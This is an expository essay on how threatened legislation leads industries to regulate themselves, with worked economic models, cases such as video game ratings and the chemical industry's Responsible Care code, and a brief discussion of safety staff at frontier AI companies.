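# Regulatory threats, corporate self-regulation and the standing of safety staff inside companies

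## Voluntary rules adopted under the threat of law

Companies and industries often adopt voluntary rules partly because they expect a legislature or an agency to impose stricter ones otherwise. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) lists research on this practice in broadcasting, energy, breakfast cereals, mining, Swedish textiles, hedge funds and internet platforms. The threat of regulation may also change the standing of employees who argue for more caution, such as privacy officers and safety researchers.

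American video game makers went from the threat of a law to voluntary rules in less than a year. In late 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl, alarmed by violent games such as Mortal Kombat and Night Trap, began preparing a law to create a national ratings board. On December 9, the day of their first hearing, a coalition of more than 100 companies announced that it would develop its own ratings. The companies wanted to head off a mandatory federal system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Executives Aren't Kidding Around With Ratings System* (1993). Kohl told the game makers, "If you don't do something about the problem, we will." The film studios provided a model, since they had adopted ratings to escape government regulation after a 1968 Supreme Court ruling.

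Lieberman introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* in the U.S. Senate in February 1994. The bill would have created a five-member commission to work with the industry on voluntary ratings for a year, after which the commission could have issued binding regulations. If it judged the industry's own standards adequate, it would have reported this to the President and shut down 90 days later. The bill would also have exempted the companies' joint work on ratings from antitrust law, under which competitors who agree on common rules can face charges of collusion. By the end of July the companies had a trade association, a rating board and five age categories. Supermarket News reported in *Rating system gets 2 senators votes* that Lieberman said the senators would drop their bill once the ratings were in use. Congress never passed the bill.

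The senators' threat gave bitter rivals a reason to cooperate on ratings, but the idea of ratings came earlier. Sega had begun rating its own games in June 1993, six months before the hearing, and wanted a common system, but Nintendo would not join anything Sega had created. This account comes from Harris (2019), in *Prologue and Part 1*, the opening of an oral history that the rating board itself arranged for its 25th anniversary. The heads of the largest companies met only after the hearing, in Las Vegas in January 1994, and agreed to form an association. Jack Heistand, the Electronic Arts executive who proposed it, recalled in Harris's *Part 2* (2019) that without self-regulation "others were going to do it for us", though he also thought ratings were right in themselves.

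### Self-regulation, co-regulation and regulatory threats

Self-regulation means rules that a firm or an industry sets for itself and that no law requires. A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a firm's public promise to follow such a rule. Co-regulation involves the state more directly, and scholars and officials define it in different ways. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, use the word for rules that public and private bodies make together, and use "regulated self-regulation" for private rule-making inside a framework that legislation sets. The institutions of the European Union adopted a narrower definition in 2003, under which co-regulation exists where a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as companies or trade associations, with reaching them (quoted in Verbruggen 2017, *Private Regulation in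 EU Better Regulation*). Verbruggen points out that self-regulation is only part of private regulation, which also includes rules that campaign groups write for companies.

The 1994 game ratings were self-regulation under any of these definitions. If Congress had passed the bill, ratings that the companies worked out with the federal commission would have been co-regulation in Héritier and Lehmkuhl's sense.

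A regulatory threat is the prospect that a government will impose binding rules, or use powers it already has, if firms do not change their conduct. The threat creates no legal duty, so a firm that ignores it breaks no law but risks later action by officials. A firm that breaks an enacted rule is liable to a penalty, and can usually contest the rule or the penalty in court. The enacted counterpart of a threat is a minimum rule, a binding requirement that sets the least a firm may do.

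Officials seldom say what will happen if a company doesn't comply. Álvarez Ugarte therefore counts as a threat anything an official with regulatory power says or does that expresses or implies a wish for different conduct, even if the official names no consequence. Álvarez Ugarte gives the example of the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, who pressed television networks in the 1970s to set aside family viewing time. The broadcasters complied quickly, though the chairman later testified that this was only a suggestion. The legal scholar Tim Wu defines threats more narrowly, excluding ordinary guidelines, studies and reports.

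The wide definition covers quiet pressure that the tighter one misses, but it also covers almost any conversation between a regulator and a company, which makes it hard to say what would count as a firm not under threat. A firm's own belief about a threat explains its conduct better than the official's wording does. A threat is credible if the firm thinks the government will probably carry it out and that this would do the firm real harm.

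Álvarez Ugarte also sorts threats by how public and how formal they are, from committee hearings, which are both, to telephone calls from an official's aide, which are neither. Researchers can see hearings and draft bills much more easily than calls, so the published evidence probably overstates the share of threats that officials make publicly.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Private actors sometimes regulate themselves because the state might otherwise intervene. Political scientists call this ongoing possibility of intervention the "shadow of hierarchy". Hierarchy here means the authority of legislatures and executives to decide a matter whether or not the affected parties agree.

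Kazama (2021), in *ガバナンス・ネットワークと「ヒエラルキーの影」* ("Governance networks and the 'shadow of hierarchy'"), traces the idea of a "shadow of hierarchy" to a 1975 study of German federal ministries by Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf. A minister could formally settle any dispute between departments by order, but the departments settled most disputes by bargaining with each other. Each department had a good idea of whether its political superiors would back it if the talks failed, and knew that those superiors had time for only a few disputes. So the departments tended to agree on something close to what the minister would have ordered, with less effort than independent parties would have needed. Scharpf compared the minister's unused authority to a "fleet in being", a navy that constrains its enemy while staying out of battle.

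During the 1990s Scharpf made this a general theory of negotiation. In *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, Scharpf (1993) argued that negotiators achieve more when they work inside an existing structure, whether a hierarchical organisation or a network of partners used to cooperating. The theory mattered because so much policy is negotiated. Scharpf and Mohr (1994) observed in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* that ministries, coalition parties, regional governments, employers and unions often bargain over decisions that democratic theory assigns to an elected government and its parliament.

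Scharpf then extended the argument from ministries to industries. He took German environmental policy as his model, in which industry could regulate itself as long as this worked but would face strict legislation if it did not. A government might prefer this to giving orders for two reasons, which Kazama summarises from Scharpf's 1997 book. Subordinates control much of the information their superior needs, and nothing guarantees that the superior will use authority for the public good rather than private advantage. Companies that negotiate their own rules use their own knowledge, and the threat of legislation discourages any one of them from leaving the cost to the others.

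Adrienne Héritier and colleagues applied the idea to European industry in the 2000s. The European Commission was then relying more on private bodies in technical fields, and Héritier and Lehmkuhl asked whether such arrangements could work without the possibility of legislation. In their account, a firm's response depends on how likely legislators are to act and on what the resulting law would contain. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, concluded from two European industries that the threat of legislation did prompt firms to regulate themselves. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, described this as a widespread belief among policy scholars, but found evidence against it in the case of freight containers.

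Kazama doubts that the theory can soundly be extended from ministries to industries. Departments in a ministry answer to the same superior and hear from that superior constantly, so they learn what an order would say. A government and an industry have no comparable relationship. Companies may misjudge what a legislature wants or whether it can act, and the theory is less useful then than its German origins suggest.

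### New laws, existing powers and public pressure

Threats differ in who has to act to carry them out. Lieberman and Kohl needed majorities in both houses of Congress and the President's signature. Threats of new legislation are therefore slow and uncertain to carry out, but the resulting law can bind a whole industry and create new duties.

An agency that already has legal powers can open an investigation or bring a case without a vote in the legislature, so a single official may carry more weight than a famous politician. Álvarez Ugarte contrasts a lone senator writing to a large online retailer with one board member of an antitrust authority who can propose action against it. Wu (2011), a prominent defender of such threats, argued in *Agency Threats* that they suit rapidly changing industries, where a regulator does not yet know enough to write a good rule. Wu thought the case for them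 was much weaker in settled industries. Critics answer that threats give officials wide discretion that is hard to control.

Firms may respond to boycotts, scandals and campaigns in the same way as to regulatory threats, even though these pressures involve no state power. Töller, whose 2017 study of the pharmaceutical industry Kazama discusses, argued that social pressure explains self-regulation better than the shadow of hierarchy does. On this view, governments turn to threats because they lack the ability to regulate directly, and firms that notice this have little reason to fear the threats. Consumers and campaign groups can still damage a firm's reputation.

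Legal and commercial pressure often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one led to a voluntary rule. A week after the first Senate hearing on video games, Toys "R" Us stopped selling Night Trap. By March 1994, Walmart had agreed to stock only games with ratings. Game publishers that year had commercial reasons to want ratings whatever Congress did, but the retailers might not have acted without the hearings.

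### The people inside who argue for caution

An internal advocate is an employee who, as part of the job or out of conviction, presses the firm to be more cautious than it would otherwise be. Examples include equal-opportunity officers, chief privacy officers and the staff who decide what a social media company removes from its platform. They write reviews and risk assessments for the firm's management and object in meetings. Some have a formal right to delay a product.

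A whistleblower discloses suspected wrongdoing, typically to a regulator or the press, and depends on legal protection against retaliation. An internal advocate may never disclose anything and may have no wrongdoing to report, only a risk that colleagues take less seriously. Lobbyists tell the government what the firm wants, whereas an internal advocate may tell the firm what the government is likely to demand. The same person can hold more than one of these roles over a career.

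The closest equivalent to a safety employee in the video game case was Arthur Pober, who worked for neither of the big companies. Pober ran a self-regulatory body for children's advertising, and Sega and Nintendo both sat on its boards. In 1993 Pober was hearing in Washington that the government was looking at games, and every few months urged the two companies to set up ratings. Pober told Harris that they answered, "Yeah, yeah, yeah." Sega later put Pober in charge of its own rating council, and in 1994 the industry made Pober head of the common board. The companies seem to have taken the same advice more seriously as legislation came closer. However, the story rests largely on Pober's memory a quarter of a century later, and an outside adviser risks less than an employee who has to go on working with the people who disagree.

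A more recent group of internal advocates works at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies' safety teams test models for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), study how to keep models under human control, and advise on whether a model is ready for release. The companies have also published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that different model capabilities require. For example, a company might have to add protections before releasing a model that reaches a certain level of skill in biology. The first frameworks were voluntary, as were the pledges the companies made to governments from 2023. Some safety team members do ordinary engineering and are not internal advocates, and some advocates work in other departments.

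### Two claims about what a threat does

One claim about regulatory threats is that they make firms regulate themselves. Another is that they strengthen the people inside those firms who want caution. A press release about a new policy can seem to confirm both claims, but each needs its own evidence.

A threat of law might strengthen safety advocates inside a company, by analogy with Scharpf's ministries. Suppose a product group wants to launch and a safety team wants to wait. Both answer to the chief executive, and each guesses how the chief executive would rule on the dispute. A pending law may make the chief executive more afraid of an accident. The safety team can then expect more support and hold out for more in the bargaining, even if nobody takes the dispute to the chief executive. This is an inference from the theory, and it could fail at any step. The chief executive might think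 the law is unlikely to pass, or might fear a competitor's launch more.

A firm can also write new rules without any such shift. Threats usually reach a company through its senior managers, lawyers and lobbyists, who can respond on its behalf. A senior vice-president, a communications consultant and an outside educator all helped develop the industry's response on video games. Supermarket News reported that a three-person board would rate each game from storyboards or videotapes. A publisher could take part without giving its own staff any say in what it made. At the first hearing, Senator Lieberman had also asked the companies to stop producing the worst games, and warned them not to use ratings as a fig leaf.

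A privacy officer might use the prospect of a law to win a product change that the firm never announces, in which case outsiders would see no new rule.

Researchers can test whether threats produce self-regulation by comparing what firms publish, sell or emit before and after a threat, or by comparing firms under greater threat with firms under less. The standing of internal advocates is harder to observe, because companies rarely disclose the arguments that came before their published rules. Their standing shows in budgets and reporting lines, in who can delay a launch, and in whether a decision changed because someone objected.

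## Why a firm would restrain itself to avoid a law

Governments in Europe, Japan and the United States signed hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluters from the early 1990s, and economists began to model why firms would sign them. In their models, a voluntary agreement is a bargain in which the firm promises to pollute less and the regulator holds off on legislation. The models are mostly about pollution, but the reasoning applies to any restraint that costs a firm money and might otherwise be required by law.

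### Bargaining over a possible law

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a negotiation between a regulator and a single firm over how much the firm will cut its pollution. If they fail to agree, legislation follows with probability p, which neither can change. Each compares the offer with what it can expect if the talks fail.

Suppose, as an invented example, that restraint of level a costs the firm a². (Costs rise faster than restraint because a firm makes the cheapest changes first.) A law would require a = 10, which would cost 100. If p, the probability that the law passes, is 0.3, the firm's expected cost without an agreement is 30, so it will accept any level up to about 5.5, the square root of 30. A regulator who counts only expected restraint expects 0.3 × 10 = 3 from the legislature, and will accept any level from 3 up. Both therefore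 prefer any level between 3 and 5.5 to no agreement. If p is only 0.05, the firm's expected cost is 5 and the range drops to 0.5 to 2.2.

The range exists because the firm's costs rise steeply with restraint. Committing to a restraint of 3 costs the firm 9, while a 30 percent chance of having to reach 10 costs it 30 on average, although the expected restraint is 3 in both cases. The range runs from 10p to 10√p, and √p is larger than p for any probability between 0 and 1. Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single firm some mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and that the agreed restraint generally rises with p. If p is high enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but it may not.

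Bargaining power determines where in the range the two sides settle. At p = 0.3, a firm that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will offer 3 and pay 9. A regulator with that power will ask for 5.5, and the firm will pay 30, as much as it expected to lose without a deal. For cases in between, *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the level that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, weighted by each side's bargaining power. If they have equal power, they settle at about 4.3 when p = 0.3 and about 1.5 when p = 0.05. Even a regulator with all the bargaining power gets only 2.2 at p = 0.05, less than the 3 that a regulator with none gets at p = 0.3.

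These results usually depend on the regulator wanting what is best for society. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, could not rule out agreements that both raise firms' costs and reduce social welfare. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that programmes offering firms publicity and technical help may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax.

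### Doing just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) presents a three-stage game that centres on citizens. Firms first choose a level of voluntary restraint that they cannot later reverse, for example by building a cleaner process into a plant. Citizens then see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, they must learn about the pollution, find each other, agree on a strategy and lobby against the firms, and the outcome determines what the law requires. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

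Citizens campaign for a law only if the improvement they expect is worth the effort and expense. Firms can therefore do less than a law would require, as long as the remaining gap is too small to justify a campaign, and in this model they have no reason to do more.

Lyon and Maxwell later worked out a simpler version in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004), using the same squared cost as the example above. An advocacy group pays k to start a campaign, and a law requiring M then passes with probability p. If the firm has already reached level V, the group gains p × (M − V) on average from a campaign. The group won't start one if this gain is no more than k, so the firm has to reach M − k/p to prevent a campaign.

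Suppose again that M = 10 and p = 0.3, and that the group values each unit of restraint at 1. If a campaign costs 2, the firm must adopt 3.3 units of restraint to keep the group from campaigning. This costs the firm 11, much less than the 30 it would otherwise expect to pay. If a campaign costs 3 or more, the group will never start one, so the firm does nothing. If a campaign costs less than about 1.4, the firm also does nothing, because satisfying the group would cost more than risking the law.

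A more likely law can also lead to less voluntary restraint. The table uses the same numbers with a campaign that costs 1.

| Chance that a law passes after a campaign | Restraint that keeps the group out | Cost of that restraint to the firm | Expected cost if the firm does nothing | Restraint the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 3.3 | 11 | 15 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 6.7 | 44 | 30 | 0 |
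| 90% | 8.9 | 79 | 90 | 8.9 |

At 15 percent, the group settles for little. At 30 percent it wants much more, but the law is still unlikely enough that the firm gambles on it not passing. At 90 percent the law is nearly certain, and the firm does slightly less than the law would require. Lyon and Maxwell suggested that an issue that gains political support over the years might therefore produce early voluntary action, then a quiet period, then a second burst. This goes against a common opinion among researchers. Segerson's (2018) literature review cites several who argue that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat.

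Maxwell and colleagues found that both firms and citizens can gain when firms forestall a law. Firms gain because they would not restrain themselves otherwise. Citizens gain because they could still campaign after the firms' voluntary restraint, and would end up better off than if they had campaigned against firms that had done nothing. If they choose not to campaign, they must be at least as well off as if they had. In the example with a campaign cost of 2, the group gets 3.3 without campaigning, whereas a campaign against an unrestrained firm would bring it 3 on average, or 1 after subtracting the cost.

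The proof requires that lobbying by one side have little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Otherwise, early restraint could weaken the citizens' position so much that they would have been better off fighting from the start.

Even when the condition holds, voluntary restraint may be far below the best level for society. Because there are many citizens, each is tempted to leave the campaigning to others, so the political contest produces too little restraint, and the voluntary level can be lower still. If a campaign costs 2.5 in the example, the firm can prevent it with a restraint level of only 1.7, while a campaign would have produced 3 on average. Citizens as a group are still better off because they save the 2.5. But someone who suffers from the pollution and would never have paid for a campaign is worse off. Maxwell and colleagues' model has no such people because all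 its citizens are identical and share the costs equally. I expect such people are common in practice, which weakens the claim that everyone gains.

Maxwell and colleagues found a pattern in American toxic-chemical releases that fits their model's main prediction, that a greater threat of regulation leads to more restraint. But they warned against subsidising consumer groups too generously. In their model, if organising becomes very cheap, firms may give up on voluntary restraint and fight the law, which can leave both sides worse off.

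### When the odds depend on effort

A legislature's decision also depends on lobbying. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), a contest for influence between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby determines p. A voluntary agreement still always emerges in the model, and it is more efficient than the pollution limit the legislature might have imposed.

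Lobbyists may instead weaken what a law requires. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models this case, with a polluter giving campaign contributions to a legislator, who weighs them against the public interest. Suppose a law is certain to pass, and a firm could spend 13 on lobbying to lower the level it requires from 10 to 6. Complying would then cost the firm 36, for a total of 49 with the lobbying. A voluntary level of 7 would also cost 49, so the firm would accept any level up to that to avoid both the law and the lobbying. If the firm keeps its promise, the regulator gets more restraint than the weakened law would have required, and the firm saves its lobbying money.

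Regulators who want a law must gather evidence, answer objections about competitiveness and persuade legislators, which takes time they could spend on other problems. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator chooses how much effort to make, and more effort makes a law more likely. The firm moves first and can restrain itself before any negotiation. The more it has already done, the less the regulator would gain from a law, so the regulator makes less effort and a law becomes less likely.

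Suppose the firm in the example restrains itself to level 2 before the talks, which lowers p from 0.3 to 0.24. Its expected cost without an agreement is now about 27, of which 24 comes from the possible law and 3 from its own restraint in case no law passes. The most restraint it will accept in the talks drops from 5.5 to 5.2. A regulator with all the bargaining power therefore gets less restraint than if the firm had done nothing beforehand.

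A firm that restrains itself before negotiating with a weak regulator worsens its own bargain. If the talks fail, the firm will still keep to at least 2, so the regulator can now expect 3.9 without a deal and will not accept less. Without that earlier restraint, the firm could have settled for 3. Fleckinger and Glachant found that firms restrain themselves before negotiations only when the regulator is a strong bargainer, and that the public loses when they do.

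If the regulator cannot negotiate and must go to the legislature, early restraint always helps the public. It still makes a law less likely, but it also guarantees some restraint if the law fails, and in the model this second effect is larger. A regulator with weak bargaining power would therefore do better without voluntary agreements, but a strong one would do worse.

The result still holds when the firm can lobby against the regulator, but it depends heavily on what the regulator's effort achieves. If that effort affects only how strict the law is, and the law is sure to pass, self-regulation does not change social welfare.

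### Free riding among several firms

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so every firm benefits if the industry avoids it, but each firm would like the others to bear the cost. Economists call this free riding, and Segerson and Miceli found that it can make a voluntary agreement less likely.

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates the problem with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. A regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the firms don't do this voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 units and keep $64. If both firms volunteer, they share the cut equally, but a firm that volunteers alone has to make the whole cut. The profits are as follows, with the first firm's listed first.

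| | Second firm volunteers | Second firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| First firm volunteers | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| First firm does not | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If the first firm expects the second to volunteer, it prefers to do nothing, since $100 is more than $96. If it expects the second to do nothing, it prefers to volunteer, since $84 is more than $64. The stable outcome is that one firm volunteers and the other does nothing. The volunteer ends up with less than the other firm but would lose another $20 by stopping.

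The same logic holds in larger industries. With ten such firms and a target of 80 units, four firms could each cut 5 units and earn $75. If one of the four left, the other three would each have to cut 6.7 units and would earn less than the $64 they would get under the tax. They would abandon the cuts, the tax would take effect, and the firm that left would be worse off too. Dawson and Segerson proved that a voluntary group of this kind always exists, and that the only stable one is the smallest group whose members do at least as well as under the tax.

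An industry can therefore meet its target despite free riding, but meeting it is more expensive. The four volunteers spend a total of $100 on a cut that would have cost $40 if all ten firms had shared it. In an earlier version of the paper, Dawson and Segerson (2000) also found that free riding does not necessarily get worse in larger industries. With these numbers, about a third of the firms must volunteer, whatever the size of the industry.

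However, the ten firms might all wait for each other. No firm can meet the target alone, so none has a reason to start if the others don't. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to reach the better outcome, but they do not explain how, and their model cannot predict which firms will volunteer. It also relies on a fixed target for the whole industry, so that each volunteer knows its departure would bring on the tax. Maxwell and colleagues instead let each firm choose how much to do, and free riding then leads all the firms to do less than they would have agreed on together.

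Coordination between competitors can help with both problems. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that antitrust law should generally let firms agree on joint restraint, as the 1994 bill on video game ratings would have done. In *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, Brau and Carraro (2011) found that when an agreement benefits signatories most but also benefits other firms, it is possible only if it requires a minimum number of participants.

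Negotiating as a group also has a drawback. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) found that when several firms bargain with a regulator, the firm most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome.

### Known odds, kept promises and a single decision-maker

In the basic bargaining model, the firm and the regulator have the same estimate of p. If they disagree, the bargain may fail. Suppose the regulator in the first example thinks p is 0.3 and the firm thinks it is 0.05. The regulator wants at least 3 and the firm will accept at most 2.2, so they don't reach an agreement. They would have reached one if they had both believed p was 0.3, or both believed it was 0.05. This is one way Kazama's concern about companies misjudging legislatures could matter.

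Uncertainty can make a firm more or less cautious. Lyon and Maxwell also studied a firm that does not know how much a campaign would cost the advocacy group. In one set of simulations, where a law would have required 0.5 and campaigning was fairly expensive, greater uncertainty raised the firm's restraint from 0.32 to 0.37, because the firm wanted to guard against a group with low campaign costs. When campaigning was cheap on average, greater uncertainty lowered restraint from 0.45 to 0.39, because satisfying every group the firm might face had become too expensive, and it chose to deter only those with high costs.

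Most of the models also treat promises as binding, but few real agreements have legal force. In Glachant's 2004 model, the regulator can punish a broken promise only by going back to the legislature, which takes time. A firm that cares less about future costs than present ones will therefore sign any agreement, because signing delays the law. Suppose the firm in the first example counts next year's costs at half their value. Breaking its promise exposes it to an expected cost of 30 next year, which it counts as 15 today, so it will keep only promises of up to about 3.9. If it counts next year's costs at a quarter of their value, the limit is 2.7, which is less than the regulator could expect from the legislature without an agreement. Glachant concluded in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* that unenforceable agreements can still be better than legislation, but only where lobbying is very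 effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. Firms may also keep their promises less well as the threat of a law fades, which these models leave out.

Finally, each firm in these models is a single decision-maker with one estimate of p and one set of costs. Real companies get their estimates from lawyers, lobbyists and policy staff, who may disagree. The department that would bear the cost of restraint is also often not the one that would deal with the law. In the first example, a chief executive who raised their estimate of p from 0.05 to 0.3 would accept restraint of up to 5.5 instead of 2.2. Anyone who could change that estimate, such as an internal advocate or a lobbyist who reported that the bill was dead, would have considerable influence.

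## What studies of past industries found

Economists' models predict that firms often restrain themselves more when a law becomes more likely. To test this, researchers need to measure both the threat and the firms' response. Most of the evidence concerns pollution, partly because American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases every year since 1987.

### Two European industries

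Héritier and Eckert found that a threat of legislation prompted self-regulation in two industries, PVC plastics and paper. They also found that once the resulting voluntary agreements had forestalled legislation, the companies carried them out under only a weak threat.

The two industries then performed differently, and Héritier and Eckert attributed this to market incentives. Paper mills, for example, buy used paper as a raw material, so they have a reason to recycle even without a threat of legislation. Such a threat may therefore explain why an industry adopts a voluntary rule, but not what the rule achieves. Two cases are too few to show how large the effects of threats and market incentives usually are.

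### Toxic releases in the American states

Maxwell and colleagues looked for the effect of regulatory threats on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals between 1987 and 1992. No regulation required cuts in these chemicals, yet total releases fell by 40 percent. The researchers thought companies were responding to the prospect of state or federal rules.

They could not observe that prospect directly, so they counted the members of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, in each state. A state with many members has people who care about pollution and an organisation that can lobby, so a campaign for a law should be easier to mount there. The average state had 2.2 members per 1,000 residents, with a range of 0.3 to 8.2.

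Membership might also depend on pollution, because people who value the environment may choose to live in cleaner states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore first predicted each state's membership from other facts about it, including education levels and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote. They then compared predicted membership with the pounds of chemicals released per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries, adjusting for population, income, and land and water area.

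Each extra member per 1,000 residents was associated with a release rate lower by about 5 percent of the national average. Maxwell and colleagues called this result highly significant, but by their own figures it is only just significant at the usual 5 percent level. The result was stronger when they compared how much each state's rate fell over the whole period. Each extra member per 1,000 was then associated with an additional fall of about 11 percent of the average rate, after allowing for dirtier states having more to clean up.

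The method works only if education and voting affect pollution solely through the threat of regulation, which is doubtful. States with more graduates may attract newer factories with cleaner processes, and managers who live among environmentalists may share their views. Conservation groups can also embarrass a company without asking for a law. The release rate was also falling each year by about 9 percent of the average, for reasons that membership did not explain.

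Some of that general decline may have come from the reporting requirement itself. The government first published the figures in June 1989, which saved campaigners the expense of finding out who was polluting. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, cheaper campaigns usually mean a greater threat of regulation and more restraint by companies. States' release rates did converge over the period, except in Montana, where the rate did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggested that citizens there still found it too hard to organise, in a state that a single copper company had long dominated. They could not compare releases before and after the requirement, because nobody had collected the earlier data.

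Investors reacted to the figures too. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1995 study by James Hamilton, which found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures were published. They also cite a 1997 study by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, which found that the companies with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Shareholders may have feared new laws, but they may also have feared lawsuits or lost customers, and the studies cannot separate these explanations.

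The most direct sign of a federal threat came in February 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut the same 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The request was voluntary, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of the 17 fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22 percent for the other chemicals that factories had to report. Maxwell and colleagues thought the request may have signalled coming regulation. But the agency also offered good publicity and technical help, and critics accused it of overstating the programme's results.

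### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Maxwell and colleagues measured a threat and what companies released, but did not study a particular voluntary rule. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied such a rule without measuring a threat. They asked whether chemical companies that had signed up to their industry's code improved faster than those that had not.

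The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade association, created the Responsible Care code in October 1989. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Jennifer Nash, who compared such codes across industries, found that trade associations imposed them only where citizens and government thought an industry lacked self-control or was inherently unsafe. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes the association's environmental efforts as a tool to discourage new regulation.

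Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. It required companies to perform certain functions and employ certain specialists, but did not specify how much pollution they should cut. Under the pollution code, a company could satisfy the demand for "ongoing reduction" by using less office paper or redesigning a production process. A company could therefore create specialist posts without reducing its toxic emissions.

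Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox used the government's 1987 to 1996 release figures for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and line of business that year. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members. They were large and owned about a third of the plants.

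Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, were dirtier than other companies of similar size in the same lines of business. Economists call this adverse selection: a programme that cannot turn anyone away attracts companies that want to hide a poor record. Members also tended to work in dirtier lines of business and were better known. King and Lenox measured how well known companies were by asking business students in New York which names and brands they recognised.

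Members then improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The gap was small, at about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' yearly improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That comparison is weak, though, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left the programme after 1990. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had probably not helped its members improve, but were more cautious about saying it had held them back.

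Total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but reductions sped up mostly among companies that were not members of Responsible Care. After 1990 non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it, which would have given members some protection and let them relax their efforts.

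There are more innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were. They may have already made the easy improvements. King and Lenox's models explain only a small part of the variation between companies, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and stay level for years. King and Lenox also measured only emissions, and members may have done better on worker safety or emergency planning, which the code also covered.

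King and Lenox's study provides little evidence about whether regulatory threats work, because members and non-members faced the same possible laws. If fear of regulation led every chemical company to clean up, a comparison between the two groups would show no difference even though the threat had worked. The result is evidence that the code was not an effective way to turn that fear into better conduct.

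The industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and a new mandatory security programme had third-party verification. King afterwards wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, the research had played a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

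### Whether modest rules buy off stronger laws

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a weak rule can forestall a strict law. The model assumes that citizens compare the two carefully. Dana and Nadler noted in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that scholars had generally not asked whether private rules change what voters want from government.

They named one exception, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which reported survey experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. One group of activists consisted of 2,374 people with ties to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, which emailed a random sample of its members, donors and subscribers to political alerts. For another group, the researchers co-sponsored an online petition on climate change and later emailed 10,710 of its signers, about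 16 percent of whom responded.

The survey covered six environmental issues. On each, people first read a sentence or two for and against a strict law, then said whether the government should impose it. They then imagined that every company in the industry had voluntarily taken a smaller step, and answered again. In a third version, only half the companies had taken it. The researchers also varied the size of the step, as the table shows. *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) gives the full wording.

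| Proposed law | Modest voluntary step | Larger voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Require 60 miles per gallon from all new cars by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Label them from 2020 | Label them from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoid insecticides | Train farmers to use them safely | Also stop selling them for crops that attract bees |
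| Ban plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Ban wind turbines where birds may be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

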